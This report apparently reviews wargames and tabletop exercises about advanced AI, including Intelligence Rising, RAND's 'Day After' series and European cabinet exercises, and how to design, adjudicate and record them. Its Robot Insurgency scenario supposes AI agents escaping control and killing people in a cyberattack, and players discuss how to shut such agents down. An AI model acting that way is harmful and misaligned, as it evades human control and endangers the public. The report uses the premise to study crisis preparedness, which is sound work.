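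The sponsor and the designer have to agree on the purpose before either writes a scenario. In *Getting the Most Out of Your Wargame*, a commentary for War on the Rocks, Bartels (2016) advises sponsors to say clearly what they hope to learn and then leave the designers room to work. She adds that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses.

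Some questions don't belong in a game. A later article in War on the Rocks points out that a game cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform. Similarly, the Friday game can't show whether the institute's tests detect dangerous models, so the designer has to assume a test result and study what people do with it.

Lawfare lists teaching as a separate use of games, alongside exploration and analysis. A teaching game can succeed even if nobody writes anything down, as long as the players learn something. A ministry that buys one expecting policy findings will probably be disappointed.

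### Format and cost

Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare three formats. In a decision game, the facilitator describes a situation and asks the players what they would do and why. Their choices usually have no consequences in the story, so nobody has to work out what happens next. A tabletop exercise takes longer to prepare and play, but one facilitator can often run it. A full-scale wargame can take over a year to plan and more than a week to play. It needs several facilitators, note-takers and a "white cell", a group whose only job is to decide the results of the players' actions.

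The player hours in this table assume a decision game with 8 people, a tabletop exercise with 12 and a five-day wargame with 40.

| Format | Playing time | Player hours | What it records best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision game | One to two hours | Up to 16 | Individual choices and the reasons for them |
| Tabletop exercise | Usually a few hours | About 50 | Disagreements, missing powers and missing plans |
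| Multi-day wargame | Several days or more | About 1,600 | How choices affect one another over many moves |

A hundred decision games would take no more of the players' time than one long wargame. It would make sense for the institute to run a few short games first, with different officials, and to build a longer one only around the point where the officials got stuck. Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly recommend using decision games to develop tabletop exercises quickly.

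### Roles and information

There is some evidence that role-playing a conflict predicts the parties' decisions better than asking an expert what the other side would do. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites research in which both experts and novices predicted badly when they only imagined themselves in another party's position. Groups whose members took the opposing roles and interacted with one another came much closer to what the real parties had decided.

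An actor needs a player if its choices could change the answer and nobody can safely guess them. The Friday game needs players for at least the institute's director, the minister, the chief executive of the company releasing the model, and a rival who plans to release one on Tuesday. The facilitator can play the newspapers.

Choosing people for the roles is difficult. An official who has held the post knows which lawyer to call in an emergency but may also want to defend the department's record. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about but knew much less about what matters to the head of an AI laboratory. They tried briefing each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand, and for a later version they wrote sheets describing each character and organisation. They also told players to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of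 thumb, one action in ten should be one that the player thinks the real actor would have only a 10 percent chance of taking.

Players should start with different information. Suppose the director knows that the alarming result came from a single test, the chief executive knows that three customers already have the model, and the minister knows neither. The game can then show whether the minister learns these facts before having to decide. It can't show this if every player gets the same briefing sheet.

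### Turns and permitted actions

The length of a turn determines which problems players can see. If each turn represents two years, a three-day delay in finding the right official will never appear. The Friday game might have three turns, set on Friday evening, Saturday night and Monday morning. A game about whether the institute can recruit enough engineers would need turns of about a year.

The designer also has to decide whether teams move one after another or all at once. If they take turns, the last team can adjust to everyone else's moves. When they write down their actions at the same time, each has to guess what the others will do, which is closer to how rival companies make decisions.

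A menu of permitted actions speeds up play and makes groups easier to compare, but players can't choose an option the designer missed. Open actions avoid this problem, though players can also have too many options. In Avin and colleagues' game, as AI advanced and the list of research projects grew, some players chose at random or took the first project that seemed good enough. The researchers attribute this partly to the rules, but suspect that real decision-makers would face the same difficulty.

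### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Avin and colleagues' game is now called Intelligence Rising. It began as a free-form role-play in which people chose their own roles and the facilitator decided what happened. After about two years, the designers fixed the teams and added rules for research. In the version that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, two teams play the governments of the United States and China and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. A team usually has two or three people. A round goes roughly like this:

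1. The teams discuss strategy and negotiate with one another.
2. Each team writes two policy actions in its own words. It might propose a treaty, lobby a government or hack a rival.
3. Each team assigns its AI talent, a score that stands for its research capacity, to new technologies or to products.
4. The facilitator resolves every team's choices together, so that no team can react to the others before committing itself.
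5. The facilitator tells the players what has happened in the world and updates the scores.

The slides given to players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, allow four to six rounds of about half an hour. At least one of a team's two actions must be public, and the other can be secret. The procedure for secret actions needs a clear explanation. In one game, the person playing Alphabet wanted to research AGI in secret but did it openly because he didn't understand the procedure, and China attacked the company. An observer could easily have mistaken the war for a finding about AI races rather than a result of confusion about the rules.

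Players research technologies along a technology tree, completing early ones before they can start on later ones. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree contains AGI and "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialised systems that could transform the world as much as AGI. New technologies bring advantages but also "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce.

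The facilitator tracks four resources for each team: hard power (mainly military), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. A team can win by safely developing one of the two technologies at the top of the tree, or by keeping one of its resources at least three points above the next highest team's for a full turn. Everyone loses if someone develops one of those technologies without enough safety work, or if global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, falls to zero. Every two turns the American team faces an election, which the facilitator decides with dice after considering events such as unemployment or foreign interference.

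Small details of these rules can change how people play. On the players' slides, a 5 or a 6 on a six-sided die is a success, so each die has a one in three chance. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. Suppose that a single success completes a project and that a company has four units:

| Successes needed | Four units on one project | Two units on each of two projects |
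|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 80% for at least one, 31% for both |
| Two | 41% | 21% for at least one, 1% for both |

A company should split its talent between two equally valuable projects if each needs only one successful die roll, because it has the same chance of finishing at least one and might finish both. If a project needs two successes, the company should concentrate its talent on one. A designer who wants to study why AI talent gathers in a few laboratories therefore has to avoid dice rules that make concentration the better strategy from the start.

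The limit of two actions makes attention scarce, since a government that uses both on an election has none left for AI. The designers also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, and set up the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The victory conditions reward a team for dominating the others. Anyone who reports that governments fell behind, or that players competed, should also report that the game's design encouraged these outcomes.

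### RAND's "Day After" exercises and Tsunami

RAND's "Day After" exercises take two hours and require no preparation, so that busy officials will agree to play. RAND researchers have run hundreds of them, according to *"Day After" AGI Games*. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Infinite Potential*, a report on four plays of one scenario.

Between 10 and 16 people play senior members of the American government, meeting to advise the president on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an office but need not imitate the person who holds it. After an expert briefs them on the crisis, they discuss the courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared and recommend what to do. In the second turn, they receive news that changes the problem, and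 at the end they review their first response. Some groups also ask what the government could have done beforehand.

Some scenarios introduce new information that makes players reconsider advice they gave less than an hour earlier. In one reported by Smith and colleagues, the first turn begins with a cyberattack of unknown origin that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Another scenario, Two Moonshots, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, begins with a Chinese programme to build AGI within 12 months for 200 billion dollars. An American company then says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support.

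Because RAND writes the second turn in advance, every group faces nearly the same problem, which makes their discussions easier to compare. But players don't find out what their own advice would have led to. If they recommend shutting down a power grid in the first turn, they won't learn in the second whether that helped. The list of prepared options saves time but makes players less likely to think of new ones.

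Note-takers listen for issues, capabilities and playbooks. An issue is something the players had to judge before they could act, and it shows what information the government should collect now. A capability is something the players wished they had, which makes it a candidate for investment. A playbook is a response plan that someone should write before a real crisis. In the Friday game, a note-taker might record the issue "Can the developer withdraw the model from its three customers?", the capability "a laboratory that can repeat the test overnight" and the playbook "a plan for emergency delays that names the official in charge".

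The note-takers also record needs that the discussion only implied. This requires interpretation, so it would be prudent to have two of them work separately and compare their lists.

The mix of players varied widely across the four groups. One consisted of eleven current or former officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its twelve players. Variety helps if the sponsor wants to collect ideas, but junior analysts can only guess at who really has the authority to act.

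Tsunami, another RAND game, follows states as they develop AGI and then deploy it. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes it as a way to explore how AGI would affect relations between states and how national leaders would make decisions about it. The leaders have to fit the technology into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. The other two designs largely leave out deployment, because Intelligence Rising can end when a team builds AGI and a "Day After" exercise lasts for one crisis. Deployment raises different questions for the testing institute, such as whether a government would let it delay a system that a rival state's army was already using.

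### Who decides what happens

Once players can affect the story, someone or something has to adjudicate, which means deciding what their actions bring about. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, sorts the methods by how much they leave to human judgement:

- In rigid adjudication, a fixed rule has the last word. It is fast and treats everyone alike, but it fails when a player does something the rule doesn't cover.
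- In free adjudication, referees decide from their own knowledge. They can handle any action and explain the result, but they work slowly and their opinions affect the outcome.
- Semi-rigid adjudication gives referees a rule and lets them depart from it. Intelligence Rising works this way, with dice for research and a good deal of judgement about policy.
- In open adjudication, the players discuss the likely result themselves, which can take up everybody's time.

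Chris Engle invented the matrix game, an orderly form of open adjudication. A player states an action and argues that it should succeed, and opponents argue that it should not. The referee then sets a probability of success and rolls dice. To keep the discussion short, some facilitators limit each side to its three best reasons.

Turnitsa also separates methods that use chance from those that use expected values. If a naval gun fires 100 rounds and each has a 25 percent chance of hitting, a referee can record 25 hits. Expected values work for many small events but not for a single large one. A treaty with a 40 percent chance of working either works or fails, and a referee who always chose the more likely result would never let it succeed.

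### An inspection agreement, from argument to roll

Suppose the American and Chinese teams in a matrix game agree to admit each other's inspectors to their largest AI data centres. The players have already decided that the two countries will sign, so the referee should use dice only for what no player controls, which here is whether the inspections work. The American team therefore states the result it wants: within a year, inspectors have working access to every data centre above the agreed size.

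The team gives three reasons. Data centres of that size use so much electricity that neither country could easily hide one. Both governments can compel companies to give access to their facilities. A serious AI accident in the previous turn has also frightened both leaders.

The Alphabet team replies that companies will stall, because an inspector could steal the files that make up a trained model. Tencent's team adds that both militaries will claim exemptions for their own sites. It also objects to the third reason, because the accident explains why the leaders signed but gives little indication of whether inspectors will be let in.

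The referee accepts the objection and drops that reason. A simple convention is to start at 50 percent and add or subtract 10 points for each convincing argument. Two reasons on each side would leave the chance of success at 50 percent, but the referee thinks military exemptions are a particularly serious obstacle and counts them twice. That lowers the chance to 40 percent, so a roll of 1 to 4 on a ten-sided die means success. Before rolling, the referee announces the figure and asks whether anyone thinks it is badly wrong. Nobody does. The die shows a 6, so the action fails.

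The attempt has failed, and the referee draws on the arguments to say how. Inspectors visit the commercial data centres, but both armies turn them away from the military ones. In the next turn, the American team has to choose between leaving the agreement and staying in one that covers only part of the problem. This result is more useful than "the treaty fails" because it gives the players a decision to make.

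A fixed rule could have produced similar odds. If the team had spent four points of soft power on four dice and needed two successes, its chance would have been 41 percent. Rolling the dice would have taken seconds, but nobody would have mentioned military exemptions. A facilitator ruling alone could have thought of the exemptions, but the players might then have suspected that the ruling reflected the facilitator's own dislike of treaties.

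If the roll had succeeded, the agreement could still have broken down later. Under an optional rule in Intelligence Rising, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties put more effort into verification, so players have a reason to negotiate the details.

When a game is meant to compare conditions, it is better to fix the results of chance events in advance and make them the same for every group. If a die decides that one group's inspections succeed and another's fail, the groups may behave differently because of the roll rather than the condition the designer varied.

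### Records and debrief

The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, sees their main value in the choices that lead to an outcome rather than in the outcome itself. A record containing only "the release went ahead" is therefore almost useless. For each important decision, the note-taker should record who made it, when, what that person knew, which options the group rejected and why. If the facilitator set odds, the notes should include them, the arguments behind them and the result of the dice roll.

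Here is an entry of that kind from the Friday game: "Saturday, 21:40. The director asks the chief executive for a voluntary delay. She doesn't know that a rival will release on Tuesday. She rejects a public warning because it might tell attackers what to look for." Another analyst could disagree with her reasoning, or ask how she would have acted if she had known about the rival.

Such notes have to be part of somebody's job. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied. Clients received written reports on about a quarter of the games. For many of the others, the facilitators had to rely largely on memory, sometimes years later.

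The debrief should start as soon as play ends, while players can still remember why they acted as they did. Avin and colleagues use it to reveal hidden information and to ask players how well they met their roles' goals. Players also say what surprised them and record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. These objections can expose gaps in the facilitator's knowledge. The facilitator should also disclose the game's assumptions, as Avin and colleagues do with their assumption that AI progresses quickly.

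Two additions take almost no extra effort. Players can write down their answers before anyone speaks, so that the most senior person doesn't set the tone. After a close die roll, the facilitator can ask what each team would have done if the roll had gone the other way.

### Faults and how they show

The best-known scripted game is probably Millennium Challenge, an enormous American military exercise in 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general commanding the opposing side, used small boats and missiles to sink much of the simulated American fleet. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and the American side won. Bartels calls it a "famously failed wargame". A scripted game ends the same way whatever the players do. Before play begins, a sponsor can ask the facilitator which moves would make the favoured plan fail, and if there are none, the event is a demonstration.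 RAND's prewritten second turn is not the same fault unless someone presents it as the result of the players' advice.

An idle opposing team makes any plan look good. CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, which draws on experience leading the enemy side in nine military wargames over five years, argues that players learn nothing without an effective opponent. A game has this problem if its notes show that the opponents only responded to events and every surprise came from the facilitator. In the Friday game, one sign would be the chief executive agreeing to a delay at the first request. The designer should give that player a lawyer to help and a reason to refuse, such as the rival's release on Tuesday.

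Facilitators who steer a game often don't realise they are doing it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had helped design the game, and they differed in how they ruled on the nationalisation of a company or the safety of an advanced system. One warning sign is that results vary more with the facilitator than with the players. Another is that players stop trying to persuade each other and start guessing what the facilitator wants to hear. Announcing the odds helps, as does having someone other than the discussion leader adjudicate.

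A game is missing a role if players keep asking the facilitator to speak for the same absent party. Intelligence Rising's designers left out many actors because, in early plays, teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. But the designers concede that their focus on big firms missed the small start-ups that went on to develop some of the most innovative AI. A designer can keep one seat empty and fill it during play if players ask for the same party several times.

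The last fault often appears only in the final report. An article in War on the Rocks describes a game that its participants praised to their agencies. The designer reported to the American defence secretary on who attended and how effective the game was, then concluded from that one game that the military needed a much larger force. This became the dominant view for a time. A report on the Friday game could repeat the fault with a line such as "participants felt coordination should improve". The minister would learn more from reading that, at 21:40 on Saturday, nobody in the room could name the official with the power to stop the release.

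## What games about advanced AI have shown

Games about advanced AI have recorded what players did and what they said governments would need. These requests are weaker evidence than behaviour, because a player can ask for a new laboratory without paying for it or giving up anything else. Most findings about behaviour come from Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and companies competing to build advanced AI. RAND's "Day After" games, in which players advise the American president on a prepared crisis, have mostly produced requests, along with a useful record of where the players disagreed.

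### Races and fragile agreements in Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which totaled almost 200 hours, or about four and a half hours each. The game is mainly for teaching, so the players came to learn about AI's risks and politics rather than to supply data.

The data came from the three senior facilitators. A specialist in elicitation (structured questioning that draws out what people know) asked them what decision-makers need to understand about AI in the next ten years, which storylines and strategies recurred, and how running the game had changed their own views. The facilitators therefore identified recurring patterns from memory, often without written records to check.

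The teams usually raced to develop AI, which made the game's world unstable even before anyone built AGI, because rapidly improving systems were already reshaping society. Teams also tended to form an American and a Chinese bloc, with each government close to its country's companies. These partnerships were uneasy, since a firm may want to sell abroad what its government wants to keep secret. Espionage was also a recurring feature. A team that has spent several turns on a technology can lose its lead in one turn if a rival steals the work. The facilitators count cybersecurity among the game's main themes.

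Governments in the game tended to make AI policy late, as its design encouraged. But the players knew from the start that the game was about AI, whereas a real cabinet busy with an election or a recession would not know to focus on it. A real cabinet could therefore easily act late too.

International agreements came up repeatedly in the games, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint is hardest to sustain when both sides believe AGI is close. Teams that put off negotiating until the technology looks dangerous are negotiating at that point, which makes cooperation harder. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game, for better or worse.

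Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge limits in both the game and their study of it. Besides the narrow cast and the facilitators' part in the design, they note that the game's strategic scale leaves players no time to work through some subjects in detail, such as supply-chain disruptions and responses to cyberattacks, though these often come up.

### Five crises from RAND

A two-hour "Day After" game covers only one such crisis. Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, reported in October 2025 that his team had run 52 games with nine scenarios in about a year. The table describes five scenarios with published findings.

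| Scenario | The crisis | Games and players |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China starts a crash programme to build AGI; an American company then says it already has AGI and asks for help | 6 games |
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people; AI agents outside anyone's control turn out to be responsible | 4 games with 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials |
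| Cyber Surprise | A new Chinese AI system closes the security holes that American spies relied on; cyberattacks then hit American industry and Taiwan | 6 games with RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials |
| Viral Uplift | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons | 10 games with 119 officials, analysts and specialists |
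| Societal Warfare | A Chinese influence campaign exploits anger about AI and escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure | 7 games with former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers |

Gregory Smith co-wrote the RAND reports on all of these except Cyber Surprise, with different colleagues each time. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article from March 2026, summarises that scenario's findings.

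### Who did it, and how long is there to act?

In all four Robot Insurgency games, the players argued about who had carried out the attack. According to Smith and colleagues, this mattered so much because the answer determined how to treat China:

| If the attacker was | Players favoured | China's part in the response |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and forestalling Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
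| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Welcome member |
| AI agents outside anyone's control | Locking down networks quickly, before the agents could spread | Essential partner |

A government cannot easily mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close technical cooperation. The players therefore also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

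The scenario does not identify the attacker in the first turn, so the players were almost bound to ask for better ways to trace an attack. The wide differences among their preferred responses are more informative, because identifying the attacker could have waited if the same response had suited every suspect.

Uncertainty also made players more aggressive. In Robot Insurgency, players did not know whether more attacks would follow, so they favoured preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. In Cyber Surprise, many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or to use any remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They gave this advice without knowing whether China had ordered the attacks, and without reliable information about how capable the Chinese system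 was or how far comparable American models had progressed.

Real advisers might be less willing to escalate than RAND's players were, because they would expect the other side to retaliate. RAND writes the second turn in advance, so no Chinese team could respond to the sabotage that players had just recommended.

Two Moonshots shows how much players' advice depended on the beliefs they brought to the game. Smith and colleagues report that players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage called for a more forceful response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. These players also gave more serious thought to measures that could help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American progress. Those who put safety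 first would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

Players on both sides of this argument had heard the same briefing, so a sponsor could, perhaps unintentionally, get either recommendation by choosing whom to invite. A simple precaution is to ask players before the game whether they think AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, and to publish their answers with the recommendations.

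In Viral Uplift, the players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. If AI mainly helps groups that already have laboratories and trained staff, intelligence agencies can watch those groups. But if it gives almost anyone the same ability, there are too many suspects to watch, and restricting the models makes more sense.

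Smith and colleagues report that the capability players ranked highest was better biological surveillance and early warning. Its value doesn't depend on the dispute, because it would help detect an outbreak whatever the cause. But the scenario begins after a virus has escaped, so players will naturally think first about detection and containment. A game set six months earlier, when the developer was deciding whether to release the model, might have produced a different ranking.

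### Tests, authority and plans

Across different scenarios, players repeatedly wanted the government to be able to judge AI systems for itself. In Two Moonshots, they had to decide whether China's 12-month timetable was technically credible and whether the American company had really built AGI. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted specialists who could quickly analyse the AI agents, trace their owner and establish whether the attack was intentional.

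Many players noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, so the government might need to partner with AI developers. A partnership would be quicker to set up than a public laboratory, and it could work well when the danger comes from a system other than the partner's own. It would be much less useful in the second turn of Two Moonshots, where the company with the expertise is also the one asking for support.

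Another gap was the government's authority and ability to shut down machines and networks. Every Robot Insurgency group wanted to shut down those most at risk but doubted that the government could. Officials would need to know which systems were in use and have a way to work with the companies that made or operated them, including some abroad. Some players proposed physical switches, because a command sent through compromised software might not work. In the two games where players discussed what could have been done beforehand, they raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that could turn off every delivery robot in a city, for example, would be a target for attackers.

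In Societal Warfare, nobody clearly led the response. Smith and colleagues found that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without good communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. The mixture of protest, foreign influence, hacking and violence also made it hard to identify the attacker in time to respond. Players thought the hostile messages succeeded more because people already distrusted the government and AI companies than because the messages were convincing. Since RAND had written the campaign, this explanation shows what players believed about the public but is little evidence of how the public would react.

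The players also wanted plans written before the crisis. All four Robot Insurgency groups thought that the United States should set up a back channel to China in advance, because it would be hard to create one during an emergency. In two games, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, because some thought this could wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Both groups agreed that the government should know what it wanted to tell the public, but neither decided what that should be.

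All four groups wanted to coordinate with companies, allies and civil society, but only one pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed to do so. That group asked for secure communications that the government could activate during an attack. A sponsor who had paid for only one game might well have missed this problem.

RAND has also combined findings from 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026 to identify how institutions should prepare for a period in which they might lose legitimacy, economic stability and technical control. The games used five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one set in Europe and the other on the Korean peninsula. RAND again wanted to establish which preparations governments need before a crisis, which decisions matter most once it begins, and which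 playbooks would help.

The five scenario reports cover 33 games and the two syntheses cover 26 each, for a total of 85, but this total may include some games twice. Cyber Surprise has its own report and also appears in this synthesis, and Business and Civil Society appears in both syntheses.

### When wages stop paying for the state

The other synthesis covers 26 games on economic and social disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia. Some had served in government or led businesses and civil-society groups, and others studied AI policy or worked at think tanks. Smith and colleagues used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then checked the output.

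In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond, and that governments would lose tax revenue just as more people needed help. Suppose a government raises 100 billion dollars a year, 60 billion of it from taxes on wages, and spends 5 billion on the unemployed. If AI eliminates a fifth of all wages and spending on the unemployed triples, revenue falls by 12 billion and spending rises by 10 billion. The budget is then 22 billion worse off, even if the economy has grown, unless the government finds a way to tax the profits that replaced the wages.

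Those profits may be hard to tax if companies can move them abroad, so the recommendations include international coordination on AI taxation. They also include emergency payments that a legislature approves in advance and that start once job losses pass a set threshold. Some proposals would change how people earn a living, such as pilot programmes for a shorter working week or a universal basic income. Smith and colleagues recommend testing such ideas before a crisis leaves no time to debate them.

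Players repeatedly feared that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight and influence elections or legislation. They found no good answer to competition with China. Faster adoption of AI could worsen unrest in the United States, while slower adoption could reduce the country's economic and political influence. Because players decide what to do after the disruption has arrived, the games offer little guidance on how likely it is.

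### A national champion in Europe

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the "Day After" format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members.

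The crisis involves FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government publicly supports and funds. Criminals are using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer releases a model with the same abilities and few safeguards, and anyone can download it.

At first, ministers can press FlowGPT's developer to tighten safeguards or cut off suspicious customers. In the second turn, a rival releases a model that criminals can run on their own computers, so restricting FlowGPT mostly burdens its legitimate users. Measures that don't depend on a developer's cooperation, such as protecting hospitals and power companies, are still worthwhile.

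The officials spent much of their time deciding what they were facing. Cyberattacks happen every day, and nobody had defined how many attacks, or how serious an attack, would amount to a national crisis. They therefore wanted to agree on thresholds in advance. They also lacked an assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first.

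FlowGPT's status as a national champion made the decision harder. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed a company it had failed to supervise, and damaging an asset it had paid for. The government also had no reliable way to test the model, so it depended on what the developer chose to disclose. The officials concluded that governments need independent technical capacity, and that they can use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers.

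In Two Moonshots, an American game, players often recommended investing in AI companies, relaxing energy rules for them and giving them access to sensitive or even classified data. The European exercises begin after a government has made a similar bargain and received very little information for its money. A government that expects to support a developer should therefore write testing and disclosure rights into the contract while the company still wants something from it.

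The exercises clarified some choices without settling them. Officials discussed whether to share intelligence about the attacks with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Wider sharing would help more victims but might also show attackers which methods were working. Officials were clearer about public communication, where specific advice to the organisations most at risk seemed more useful than general warnings or silence.

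### Games that players can steer

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, which informed *AI 2027*, gives players more control over the story. Some players have published their impressions. In one game, a single AI ran on nearly half the world's computing power while its developer kept it from the public. The public later gained access to the strongest models, but this hardly changed the outcome. One player thought the Chinese side had been too timid and should have pressed for an agreement early.

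The same player had also tried a version in which an unusually capable American administration, deeply worried about AI, leads an international pause. That starting point is useful for studying how a pause might break down, but not whether governments would agree to one. Another player, who had spent more than six hours on the exercise, felt they had learned about as much from a different AI game that took an hour and a half. In both games, the facilitator had to rule quickly on inventive strategies, and the results weren't always convincing.

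Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the future welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the exercise for leaders of the animal movement. In September 2025, it brought 19 of them together in Warsaw to play four rounds over three hours, in the roles of governments, AI companies, farming businesses, makers of meat substitutes, campaigners, donors and the media. The scenario begins in January 2029, as China introduces an AI-controlled system for raising caged chickens at home and across parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI.

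Familiar campaigning methods did badly. Advocates organised large protests against the Chinese system in Africa, but most consumers cared more about price and availability. China offered a cage-free version only after the European Union refused to import the chicken because it broke European rules.

Employees of AI companies also lost their influence abruptly. Vegan staff at one company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked at first, but once AGI could do their jobs, the American government ordered their dismissal. By then, other sympathetic employees who had become rich from the AI boom had given the movement hundreds of millions of dollars. The organisers concluded that advocates should build relationships with AI companies early and prepare for sudden large donations.

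Animal welfare soon became a minor issue. In the first round, the American team banned cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells). Other governments invested in meat substitutes because they feared war and food shortages. The United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed, and by the last round China was stockpiling food for a war. An earlier run of the animal version also ended with the two countries close to conflict.

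The players' lack of attention to animals may come largely from the parent game, which centres on an AI race. The organisers say they would change the rules to make players spend more of their actions on animals. RAND's paper on Tsunami, its game about states developing and deploying AGI, separates lessons about how nations might behave from lessons about how to design such games. In the animal advocates' game, the fate of the strikers is a lesson about the subject, while the lack of attention to animals may be a lesson about game design.

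### What recurs, and what appears only once

The table compares the series and separates what players did from what they requested and from what the designers wrote into the story. A dash means the published findings do not include the theme.

| Theme | Intelligence Rising | RAND's American games | European exercises | Animal advocates' game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American–Chinese rivalry | Players raced | Written into several scenarios; many players recommended escalation | – | Players moved towards war |
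| Agreements between rivals | Players made them, but they were fragile | Players requested channels prepared in advance | Officials found negotiations too slow | Players agreed a pause, which collapsed |
| Acting too late | Players made AI policy late | Players requested plans | Officials requested thresholds | Players' campaigns ran out of time |
| Governments unable to judge AI systems | – | Players requested independent expertise | Officials requested independent expertise | – |
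| Tension between states and AI companies | Players' interests conflicted | Players feared the companies' power | Written into the story | – |

The finding that agreements are hard to keep has the best support, because players struggled to keep them in two games with different designers. Players asked for independent expertise just as consistently in RAND's American and European games, but those games share a format in which a briefing leaves players short of technical facts. Getting the same result in several games does not by itself show how far it applies to the real world.

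Most themes that appear in only one series come from that series' subject. Tracing an attacker is the main concern in several of RAND's American games, but it hardly arises in the European ones, where officials know that criminals are responsible. Only the economic games deal with lost tax revenue, and only the animal advocates had to consider the price of chicken. A theme's absence from the other games doesn't show that it is unimportant, because those games would have given players little reason to raise it.

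The table also contains no case in which players received what they had asked for. Officials in several countries wanted independent tests of AI models, but none of these findings show whether players with a testing institute would have made better decisions. The institute might have established the truth about FlowGPT, or it might have produced an ambiguous result that prolonged the argument. Smith and colleagues suggest addressing this gap by running Robot Insurgency again with players who can already trace the attack quickly, to see whether that helps them respond.

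## Using language models as players and analysts

To rerun a game with one condition changed, a sponsor has to recruit another dozen officials for two hours. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play every role hundreds of times overnight. Models can also list the consequences of a policy, decide the outcomes of players' actions, and search the notes afterwards. These four uses fail in different ways, so each needs its own check.

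Many practitioners already use AI for some of this. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a World Economic Forum white paper written with the OECD, surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries and found that two thirds used AI in their work. Of these users, 69 percent used it to analyse or group trends, 63 percent to develop scenarios (about 42 percent of everyone surveyed) and 60 percent to scan for early signs of change.

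Users most often mentioned saving time as a benefit (39 percent) and unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output as a problem (30 percent). Only 53 percent of public-sector respondents thought they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 93 percent in the private sector, so a ministry may lack people who can check the results. The respondents came from the organisers' own networks and gave their opinions, and nobody tested whether AI had improved their scenarios.

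### Generating consequences and scenarios

The Futures Wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn described in 1972, is a simple method for tracing consequences. A group writes an event in the middle of a sheet of paper and asks what would happen next. It then asks the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds. Suppose the event is that the testing institute gains the power to delay any release by a month. In the first round, somebody might write that developers would submit their models before finishing them. The institute would then be testing versions that differ from the ones on sale, and buyers might eventually stop trusting its certificates.

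In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) gave this task to AI agents, each a copy of a language model with a one-word attitude, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". Six agents worked through three rounds without seeing one another's answers. Models then sorted the consequences into risks and benefits and removed duplicates. The attitudes made a difference, since in a trial without them over 90 percent of the third-round consequences were risks.

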